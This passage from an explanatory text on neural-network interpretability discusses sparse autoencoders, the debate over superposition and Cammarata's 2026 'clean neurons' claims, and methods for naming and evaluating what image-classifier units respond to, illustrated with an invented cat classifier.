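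The term |a - a'|² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The other term, the sparsity penalty, increases with each active entry, so training favours rebuilding each picture's activations from a few entries. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms. Designers also limit the size of the columns of D, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making f tiny and D huge.

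Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require researchers to specify in advance what to look for. If "car" is a pattern over several dog neurons, the autoencoder can find it and give it its own entry, without any photographs labelled "car".

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild can matter a great deal. Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the four activations of the invented classifier has entries for cat faces and tabby coats, among others, but none for sofas. The cat-face entry has the direction (1, 0, 0.5, 0), which combines pointed ears with half as much whiskers, and the tabby entry has the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). For the example photograph, the encoder gives the cat-face entry 0.9 and the tabby entry 0.7, both a little low because of the sparsity penalty. It gives every other entry zero, and the decoder's biases are also zero.

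| | E (ears) | C (coat) | W (whiskers) | S (sofa) | Effect on cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Rebuilt from the dictionary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Left out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The cat score, after the bias of 3.0 is subtracted, falls from 1.3 to 0.3, and the probability of a cat falls from 0.786 to 0.574. The two active entries have sensible descriptions, and a researcher who reported only these would conclude that the classifier relies on cats' faces and coats. The explanation would omit the sofa, which accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 drop in the score. Anyone who explains a classifier through a dictionary should therefore report how much of its behaviour is preserved when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

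*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Some of InceptionV1's neurons detect curves, each at its own angle, but they left gaps between the angles they covered. The autoencoders found more curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. At the time, this looked like good evidence that the network contained features its neurons didn't reveal.

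If two neurons respond to curves at neighbouring angles, and each also responds weakly to the angles in between, their sum will respond most strongly halfway between them. A dictionary could therefore contain the "missing" curve detector even if the network never treats that halfway angle as a separate feature. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to check whether later neurons use the sum.

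### The V shape

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, called the field's standard vision examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition "errors". Cammarata presented this view as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay rejects two of the main examples in the 2020 paper, which Cammarata co-authored. Cammarata had been among those the original examples convinced.

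According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now holds that neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape found in both cars and cats. Olah and colleagues had rejected the explanation that the neuron responds to a shared feature. A longer account from the Chinese technology publication Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, adds that the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation.

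Leiphone also explains how the original method could have misled people. Feature visualisation searches for whatever activates a neuron most, and the search can take shortcuts. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so bits of whisker and fur appear in the image, and viewers can mistake the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's group constrained the search to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most.

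The flames and the fireboats are the best part of this evidence. The V-shape description predicts that the neuron should respond to a fireboat, which nobody would expect of a neuron for cats and cars. Pointing out that cats and cars both contain a V would prove little, because almost any two objects have some shape in common. The description also has to account for the cat legs on the 2020 list. Drawn V shapes of different sizes and angles on plain backgrounds would test the description more directly, much as Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors with drawn curves.

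The pictures that suppress the neuron help a person understand it, but InceptionV1 applies ReLU, so later layers receive the same zero for a ball as for anything else that fails to activate the neuron.

According to Leiphone, the dog neurons have also been reinterpreted as detecting whether an object faces the camera and has matching left and right sides. A car seen from the front fits that description as well as a dog does. The neurons had seemed to detect dogs because the training set contains many more dogs than cars, so feature visualisation kept producing dogs. Cammarata's group used automated agents to trace the circuit and cut connections in it. They found that information about a car passes through these neurons, which add "facing forward" to it, and later reaches the circuits for classifying both cars and dogs.

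The superposition hypothesis predicts that some later neuron in this circuit should recover the car from the particular combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination. The 2020 paper showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of none in print. That is thin evidence for a hypothesis that has shaped so much later research. Still, it doesn't rule out superposition in other networks, and the invented four-neuron example shows that the arithmetic works.

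### Neurons that grow like branches

Some neurons respond to things with no obvious shape or meaning in common. Cammarata explains most of them by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one thing and extends during training to things close to it, and then to things close to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

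In Leiphone's example with pictures, a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers may come to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the grouping was random.

This changes what a researcher can do about such a neuron. If networks put unrelated meanings in one neuron to save space, knowing one meaning doesn't help a researcher find the others. If neurons gain meanings in small steps, the others should be similar to the known one, and a researcher who saves copies of the network during training can watch them appear. But knowing those steps doesn't provide a short description of the neuron, since "rapeseed flowers" would still be a poor description of one that responds to broccoli, however reasonable each step had been.

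Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to the network's design, which made the later layers overflow. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron that covers many kinds of car in the smaller versions divides into neurons for specific kinds in the larger ones.

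In a more extreme experiment reported by Leiphone, Cammarata reduced layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, unrelated features should crowd into the few remaining neurons. Instead, all 10 were reportedly interpretable and covered more, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten curve detectors with different angles. Cammarata also compared neurons with the entries of sparse autoencoders and found that the entries responded several times more broadly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Gorton's results had seemed to support, that autoencoders reveal cleaner features hidden inside the neurons.

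The retraining results depend on what counts as interpretable. A neuron for "all kinds of car" easily qualifies, but a broad enough description will fit almost any neuron. The descriptions therefore need to predict responses to new pictures, as the V shape did with the fireboats. The 99–100% figure also comes from the improved design. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, its deep layers were still messy, although the neurons that were hardest to interpret turned out to have expanded to cover related subjects. Anyone studying an older classifier still has to deal with those layers.

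### Objections, and evidence from language models

The essay caused a great deal of excitement, which several well-known researchers thought excessive. *Media Monitor* summarises their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

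Potts has a point about the essay itself, much of which rests on examples and preliminary audits, but the evidence from the retrained networks is stronger than a hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's percentages because the two measure different things. A researcher could have a good description of every neuron in a network and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata has accepted that some readers took the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

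Nanda's lack of enthusiasm may have an earlier cause. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues explained that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems directly. Neurons that are easier to read are most useful to people still trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

Much of the argument is about language models, where the evidence has also shifted towards neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. These figures depend on how weak an activation can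 be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Two more technical papers followed in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, found neurons in language models to be sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

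One of Shone and Dunlap's examples resembles the cat and car neuron. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects have almost nothing in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. It therefore has a single effect on the output, even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could likewise have a single effect on the layers after it.

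An explanation can be long even when each neuron is easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model that were in use, and its loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss for 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Cat classifiers may behave differently, but if they follow the same pattern, a larger one will have more neurons to explain.

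### Finding a unit for cat ears

If superposition is common in a classifier, a neuron that responds to cats' ears may also respond to unrelated things, and other neurons may carry some of the information about ears. In that case, the researcher should test the neuron on a wide range of unrelated pictures and look for directions that isolate ears better. If Cammarata is right, the more likely mistake is describing the neuron at the wrong level of generality. It may detect pointed shapes in general, or the ears of any animal. Pictures of similar things, such as foxes, folded paper and the corners of cushions, are the most likely to reveal this. The size of the network also matters, because a small network may have a single neuron for all animals' ears where a larger one has several.

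The choice of pictures can determine which description seems right. In a collection of pet photographs, most sharp Vs may well belong to ears, in which case "pointed ears" and "V shape" would fit a neuron about equally well. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in unexpected situations. In those situations, two such descriptions can lead to different predictions.

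In the invented classifier, whether E responds only to ears or to any V shape changes the result for a photograph of a striped cushion with sharp corners, lying on a sofa. Suppose the stripes are enough like a tabby's coat to set C to 0.8, S is 0.6 as before, and there are no whiskers. If E responds only to ears, it is 0, the cat score is 1.2 + 0.6 - 3.0 = -1.2, and the probability of a cat is 0.23. If E responds to any V shape and the corners set it to 1.0, the score is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69, so the classifier calls the cushion a cat.

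## Naming what a unit responds to

To find out whether "ears" or "V shape" better describes unit E in the invented classifier, a researcher runs many pictures through the network, records E's activation for each, and checks which description better predicts the activations. The answer depends on which pictures the researcher uses and how they score the match.

### An invented test of "cat ears"

Suppose the researcher uses 10,000 photographs and says that E "fires" when its activation is above 0.5. This invented test gives the following counts:

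| What the photograph shows | Photographs | E fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Cat ears | 500 | 420 |
| Fox ears | 120 | 100 |
| Roof gables | 80 | 50 |
| None of these | 9,300 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 |

Precision is the share of the photographs E fires on that match the description, and recall is the share of matching photographs that E fires on. "Cat ears" has a precision of 420/600, or 70%, and a recall of 420/500, or 84%. "Pointed triangle on top of an outline" also covers the fox ears and the gables, so its precision is 570/600, or 95%, and its recall is 570/700, or 81%. The broader description is better because it gains 25 points of precision and loses only 3 points of recall.

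Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. Nearly every photograph contains an object, so "an object" would have a precision near 100% but a recall of only about 6%. A description so narrow that it fitted just 20 of the cats could have a recall of 100% but a precision of 3%. One way to combine the two is intersection over union, which divides the number of photographs that both fit the description and make E fire by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 62% for "cat ears" and 78% for the triangle. Accuracy, the share of all photographs for which the description correctly predicts whether E fires, is much less useful, because predicting that E never fires would already score 94%. "Cat ears" scores 97.4% and the triangle 98.4%.

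Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures in two ways, starting from descriptions that fitted units well. In one test, they removed the mark from a random half of the pictures marked as matching, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they marked enough random extra pictures to double the number of matches, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because the things that units respond to are rare. When thousands of pictures neither fit the description nor activate the unit, agreement on those pictures can hide the errors.

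One of the measures that failed is probably the most common test in the field, in which researchers show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits them. It measures precision on those pictures, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall because they treat the description as the predictor. In their experiments, the score never fell when they made a description too broad.

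### The strongest pictures and the rest

Looking at the real pictures that activate a unit most strongly is still the quickest way to get a first idea of what it responds to, but they show only what it responds to when it is most active. The 20 photographs that activate E most strongly could all be of cats, even though 180 of the 600 it fires on are not. Anyone who saw only those 20 would write "cat ears", and all 20 would fit that label.

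The 20 photographs also can't show which part of the cat matters. This kind of confusion has happened with a real unit. Network Dissection, an early automated method, compares a unit's activations with pictures in which people have outlined many things, and returns the closest match. For unit 372 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, that was "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. The two match closely because most whiskers in photographs belong to cats, but the label "cat" would lead someone to expect the unit to respond to a cat seen from behind. A method that picks from a fixed list also returns a label even when the right one isn't on the list.

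Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how little the pictures that activate a unit most strongly reveal about its response to other pictures. They recruited more than 1,900 online workers to judge 767 units from nine image models. Each participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the new photographs were the most extreme available, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did no better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest of the nine.

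Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the task for two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation, and accuracy dropped sharply. People who had seen the photographs with the highest activations could not reliably recognise others that activated the unit nearly as strongly. In the invented collection, the 99th percentile is the photograph with roughly the hundredth-highest activation, well inside the 600 that E fires on.

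A better test takes pictures from the unit's whole range of activation, but this takes many judgements because most pictures won't contain the thing described. Ninety photographs picked at random from the invented collection would include only four or five with cat ears. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, favoured pictures that activated the unit strongly and probably contained the thing described, then corrected the score for this selection. That cut the number of judgements they needed about thirtyfold.

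The people who judged pictures for Oikarinen and colleagues were wrong about 13% of the time. Such errors matter a great deal when the thing described is rare. In the invented collection, someone with that error rate would correctly mark 435 of the 500 photographs that show cat ears, but would also wrongly mark 1,235 of the other 9,500. The researchers therefore collected two judgements per picture and combined them with an estimate from a model that compares images with text.

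With these methods, they tested descriptions of 200 neurons, half from a late layer of the convolutional classifier ResNet-50 and half from a late layer of a vision transformer. Five automatic methods produced the descriptions. The average correlation between a description and its neuron's activation ranged from 0.12 for the weakest method to 0.19 for the best. In the invented test, the correlation with whether E fires is 0.75 for "cat ears" and 0.87 for the triangle. Mistakes by the judges lower the figures for the real neurons somewhat, but automatic scoring of the same five methods gave only about 0.10 to 0.30.

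Part of the trouble may be that each description was a single phrase. When the best method could describe a neuron as a weighted mixture of, for example, "dog" and "cat", its automatic score for the vision transformer rose only modestly, from 0.30 to 0.35, and the descriptions were harder to read. The small gain suggests that much of what these neurons do at lower activations doesn't correspond to anything on the list of words.

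### Pictures made by optimisation

Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection of photographs, so it can in principle produce a pattern that no available photograph shows clearly. In practice, photographs help people predict activations better. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that people predicted activations with 82% accuracy from optimised pictures, where guessing would give 50%, and did better still with strongly activating photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that photographs worked better for every model on which they tried both.

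A more basic problem is that an optimised picture can be unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. One part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from optimised pictures with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit then passes on the activation of a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photograph, or of one that responds to doughnuts if it is an optimised picture. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Altering the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, Geirhos and colleagues could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

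Nobody expects to find such a circuit in an ordinary classifier. But the trick works because optimised pictures are very unlike photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues showed that an unaltered InceptionV1 also processes the two differently. They compared how similarly the network processed two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and an optimised picture of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the network processed photographs of cats about as differently from an optimised picture of a cat as from photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity between the optimised picture and the cat photographs rose only in the last third.

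Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing exactly which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest activations is not enough to predict whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. This is because many different functions share the same maximum. They recommended using feature visualisation to get ideas and other methods to confirm them. The reinterpretation of neuron 4e:55 fits that advice, since its visualisations had suggested that it responded to cats and cars.

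Newer methods try to keep the optimised picture closer to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until the activations in earlier layers have about the same distribution as they do for real pictures that the unit responds to. This replaces the goal of maximising the unit's activation. The method gives more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the unit. In one example, a photograph that strongly activates an ear neuron also activates an earlier unit in the background. That unit contributes nothing to the ear neuron, so the method leaves the background out.

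The results are much easier to recognise than the repetitive patterns older methods often produce. But because the method imitates real pictures, it also reproduces any bias in them. If a researcher gives it the 20 photographs that activate E most strongly, it will probably produce cat ears and no gables.

### Units that respond to something missing

Strong responses can hide an entire part of what a unit does. An ear unit could, for example, compute

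```
activation = max(0, T - 0.3·L)
```

where T is 1 if there is a pointed triangle and L is 1 if there is a long snout. Its activation is 1.0 for a cat and 0.7 for a fox. The unit fires on both, but the strongest pictures are all of cats. Nobody could discover the role of the snout by studying these pictures, because the relevant fact about them is that they contain no snouts. Maximising the activation would also produce a picture without one.

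Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied neurons in image classifiers that encode the absence of something. By their definition, a neuron does this if adding the thing to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. A negative weight from whatever detects the thing can produce such a neuron, as long as something else provides a positive input. One early unit in InceptionV1 detects a lack of colour in much this way, since nearly all its large weights are negative and come from units that detect colours.

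To find what suppresses a neuron, Hesse and colleagues looked for the pictures and patches that activate it least, measured before ReLU turns negative values into zero. They then took the 100 photographs that activated each neuron most and inserted a small patch into a corner of each:

| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
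| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The figures are average activations in the last layer before classification. The random patches made the photographs look just as strange but had little effect, so the large drop in the last row depends on what the patches contained. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer.

In ResNet-50, neurons that responded to one kind of dog often responded less when features of a similar breed were present. For example, parts of Leonbergers suppressed a neuron that mattered for recognising border collies. Hesse and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not measure how common they are. Such suppression makes sense in a classifier that has to separate many similar breeds, and it might also occur in one that has to separate cats from foxes.

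Missing such a unit can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction stopped a classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The corrected classifier still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, because it had learned to treat the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of a patch raised the figure to 43%.

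### Drawn and generated pictures

Researchers may not find enough photographs that separate a cat's ears from its fur, eyes and whiskers. They can draw or render the missing cases, as Olah and colleagues did with curves for the curve detectors. For E, useful pictures would include a cat's ears on a plain background, a cat with folded ears, bare triangles of different sizes, and downward-pointing triangles. If E fires as strongly on a triangle on top of a box as on an ear, the name "cat ears" is too narrow.

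The result is harder to interpret if E doesn't fire. The triangle may lack a furry texture that E needs, or E may respond poorly to drawings in general. Even if E fires, it may do so for reasons that rarely apply to photographs, because drawings differ from photographs, as optimised pictures do. Rendered pictures with realistic light and texture reduce both problems but take more work.

Image generators can easily produce many realistic test pictures. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in vision models, uses one, and so does CoSy, the benchmark that *LINE* uses to score descriptions. CoSy generates pictures from a unit's description and compares the unit's activations for these pictures with its activations for ordinary photographs. One of its scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does.

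This score favours descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose E responds to generated pictures as it did to the photographs in the invented test. It then fires on 84% of the pictures generated from "cat ears", 81% of those generated from the triangle description, and 6% of ordinary photographs. If ties count as half, "cat ears" scores 0.89 and the triangle description 0.88, so the worse description scores higher. The score doesn't penalise "cat ears" for omitting foxes and gables, because nobody asked the generator to draw them. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in scores based on generated pictures generally and advised against relying on such scores alone. An image generator may also draw a whole cat when asked for cat ears, so the pictures would again include fur and whiskers.

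### Descriptions written by a model

A classifier can have thousands of units, so researchers increasingly have a language model write the descriptions. They usually show it the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and ask what these have in common. Two of the five methods that Oikarinen and colleagues compared using human judgements worked roughly like this, and neither beat the simpler methods overall. The method that did best could only choose from a fixed list of words, but it was also the only one that fitted its descriptions to the full range of activations. The language models sometimes wrote very accurate descriptions, but they wrote poor ones more often than the simpler methods did. Their descriptions also tended to be too specific because they had seen only the pictures with the strongest activations.

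*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of single neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, adds a test to the process. Gemini 3.0 Pro first writes a detailed caption for each picture. A language model then compares the captions and proposes what drives or suppresses the neuron. The researchers generate new pictures to check this prediction against a computer model of the neuron's responses. Captions let the language model reason about many pictures at once, but it can only use what they mention. If they say "a cat on a sofa", the model is unlikely to propose that the neuron responds to triangles.

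Another approach needs no example pictures. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, worked with vision-language models, in which a vision network passes its results to a language model that can answer questions about pictures. They gave the model a blank white picture, added one direction from a sparse autoencoder to the activations inside the vision network, and asked the language model what it saw. The answer describes how the language model interprets that direction.

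Steering can correct a mistake that comes from looking at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. For one unit, a model that saw those pictures wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering gave a description of dense, thin branches with small dark berries. The unit was apparently responding to what was behind the bird.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 units for which the two methods' scores differed most. In InternVL3, one of the two models they studied, they based descriptions on each unit's strongest pictures, with heatmaps showing where the unit was active. Of these 300 descriptions, 125 named an animal where steering described a background. When they instead hid everything outside the active areas, the number fell to 19. Hiding the surroundings therefore helps a great deal, but these figures don't show how common the mistake is in general, because the researchers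 chose the 300 units for their large differences.

Steering alone did worse on most measures. For the other model, Gemma 3, generated pictures activated the unit more than ordinary photographs did 68% of the time with steering, 72–79% with the strongest pictures, and 79–84% with both. However, all of the study's scores used either generated pictures or the strongest photographs, so an overly narrow description would have scored only slightly lower.

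Steering also requires a language model that can already use the vision network's output. An ordinary cat classifier has no such model, and attaching one would require training. The language model's answers would then partly reflect what it had learned.

### How well people can name units

Even a perfect description is of little use if people can't form the right expectations from it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the task Zimmermann and colleagues used to test this. The researchers replaced the strongly activating example pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People choosing between two photographs should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the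 photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. Comparing each model with its own baseline reversed the two models' ranking, which weakens the 2023 conclusions about which models are easier to interpret.

Their own experiment avoids this by not offering a choice. Each participant saw an optimised picture for a unit and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one group of trials, participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the unit was active. In another, they described the unit in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

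The units came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two of the transformers had learned from pictures with class labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures, with or without captions, and serve as a starting point for many tasks. Colin and colleagues chose units that mattered for classifying a shared set of 559 photographs, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

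| Model | Clicks (average spot = 50) | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Fit is how closely a description matches the image patches that activated the unit most strongly, as scored by a model that compares images with text. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were.

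All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of about the same size, on clicks, fit and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on clicks and agreement. A researcher's feeling that they understand a unit is therefore poor evidence that their description of it is correct.

Models whose units were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher. This is encouraging for something like an ear unit, since an ear is a small, distinct part of a picture. A model's performance on vision tasks did not reliably predict how easy its units were to interpret, but with only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

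The measures have the same weakness as the older ones. If E's nine strongest photographs all showed cats, most participants would write "cat ears". The description would fit the patches and the participants would agree with each other, so the fox ears and gables would not lower either score.

### When ears and triangles always occur together

Suppose the collection contained no foxes or gables, and every pointed triangle in it was a cat's ear. "Cat ears" and "pointed triangle" would then get the same score on every measure, and adding more photographs of the same kind would never distinguish the two descriptions.

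Philosophers have argued about a similar case in frogs. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects. People often call these cells fly detectors because most such objects in a pond are flies, but a frog will also snap at a small pellet. It is unclear whether the cells detect flies and respond to pellets in error, or detect any small, dark, moving object.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If cows on dark nights sometimes make a person think "horse", a theory of meaning has to explain why the thought means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, rather than meaning "horse or cow on a dark night" and never being mistaken. A list of the thought's causes doesn't settle this, because it includes both the horses and the cows.

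With a classifier, a researcher can at least add a picture of a gable to find out whether E fires on gables, which is often all anyone needs to know. The result doesn't show whether E is a triangle detector working correctly or an ear detector making a mistake, because the activation is the same in both cases.

One reply is to look at how the later parts of the system use the response. The frog's cells trigger snapping, which is useful because it catches food, so on this view the cells detect food. In a classifier with many classes, a unit that raises the scores for cats, foxes and churches is better described by the shape they share. If it raises only the cat score, "cat ears" becomes more plausible. Looking at later use can also simplify a description, as with the neuron that adds the word "John" after two unrelated subjects.

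Fodor objected that use often doesn't settle which description is right. In a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, snapping at such things feeds the frog just as well as snapping at flies, so both descriptions explain why the response is useful. The same problem arises in training. If every triangle in the training photographs is a cat's ear, a triangle detector and an ear detector reduce the classifier's errors equally, and the later layers would give them the same weights. Use can therefore rule out some descriptions, but not distinguish between two that have always applied to the same things.

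Someone who wants to predict the classifier's behaviour can usually ignore the question of what counts as a mistake. The researcher can report that E fires on pointed triangles on top of an outline, and that in ordinary pet photographs these are nearly always cat ears. This description is longer than "cat ears", but it avoids some of the false expectations that phrase creates. People know that a folded ear is still an ear and that the corner of a cushion isn't one, but E may fire on the cushion and not on the folded ear.

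## Following the weights from simple units to complex ones

If every triangle in the collection of photographs is a cat's ear, the photographs cannot show whether unit E in the invented classifier responds to cats' ears or to triangles. The weights leading into E can help, but only once the earlier units have descriptions. For example, if one neuron responds to curves and a later one to circles, a weight of 0.4 between them means a curve raises the activation of the circle neuron.

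In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is usually a small grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier unit relative to the later one. A positive weight at the upper left means "this helps if found here", and a negative weight means "this counts against". Suppose E receives activations from two earlier units, one for edges that slope like "/" and one for edges that slope like "\", and has a bias of -1.0:

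```
from "/" edges        from "\" edges
 0.5   0   -0.5       -0.5   0   0.5
 0.5   0   -0.5       -0.5   0   0.5
```

A pointed ear has a "/" edge on its left and a "\" edge on its right. If both edges run through both rows and each edge activation is 1, the weights contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and adding the bias gives E an activation of 1.0. A "/" edge on the left alone contributes 1.0, which the bias cancels. A V has the same edges the other way round, so the total including the bias is -3.0, and ReLU turns it into 0.

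A reader can work this out without looking at any photographs. But a roof gable has the same two edges as an ear, so these weights support "pointed triangle" rather than "cat ears". "Cat ears" would be more plausible if E also had large positive weights from a unit for fur.

### Displaying weights

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to invent names for the stored values. The paper mostly uses feature visualisations as names for neurons. If a visualisation is misleading, as the one for neuron 4e:55 may have been, a reader will misinterpret every weight attached to that neuron.

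Many neurons also lacked descriptions. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If researchers can describe 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, they can describe both ends of 64% of the connections between them. If they can describe only 30% of the neurons in each layer, that share falls to 9%.

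A neuron may receive activations from hundreds of others, so Voss and colleagues needed ways to condense the grids. In one method, they took all the weights at a single position and optimised a picture for that combination of earlier neurons. For a car neuron, this produced pictures of windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. The method fails if one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture can't show them separately.

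Another way is to group earlier neurons whose weights follow similar patterns. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, explain much of how six of these detectors work. However, the groups can be polysemantic, and they do not correspond to the individual neurons on which ReLU acts.

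To connect layers that are not adjacent, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path and added up the results. If A feeds B with a weight of 0.5 and B feeds C with a weight of -2, the "expanded weight" from A to C is -1. Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the weights between adjacent layers. One neuron in layer 3b receives its strongest weights from five detectors of black and white against colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that, together, these inputs make the neuron respond to a lack of colour in the centre.

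Expanded weights ignore the ReLU between the layers, and this can make a strong influence disappear. Let x be the amount of fine texture on the left of a patch minus the amount on the right. A boundary detector that responds to a change in either direction could compute

```
A = max(0, x)        B = max(0, -x)        boundary = A + B
```

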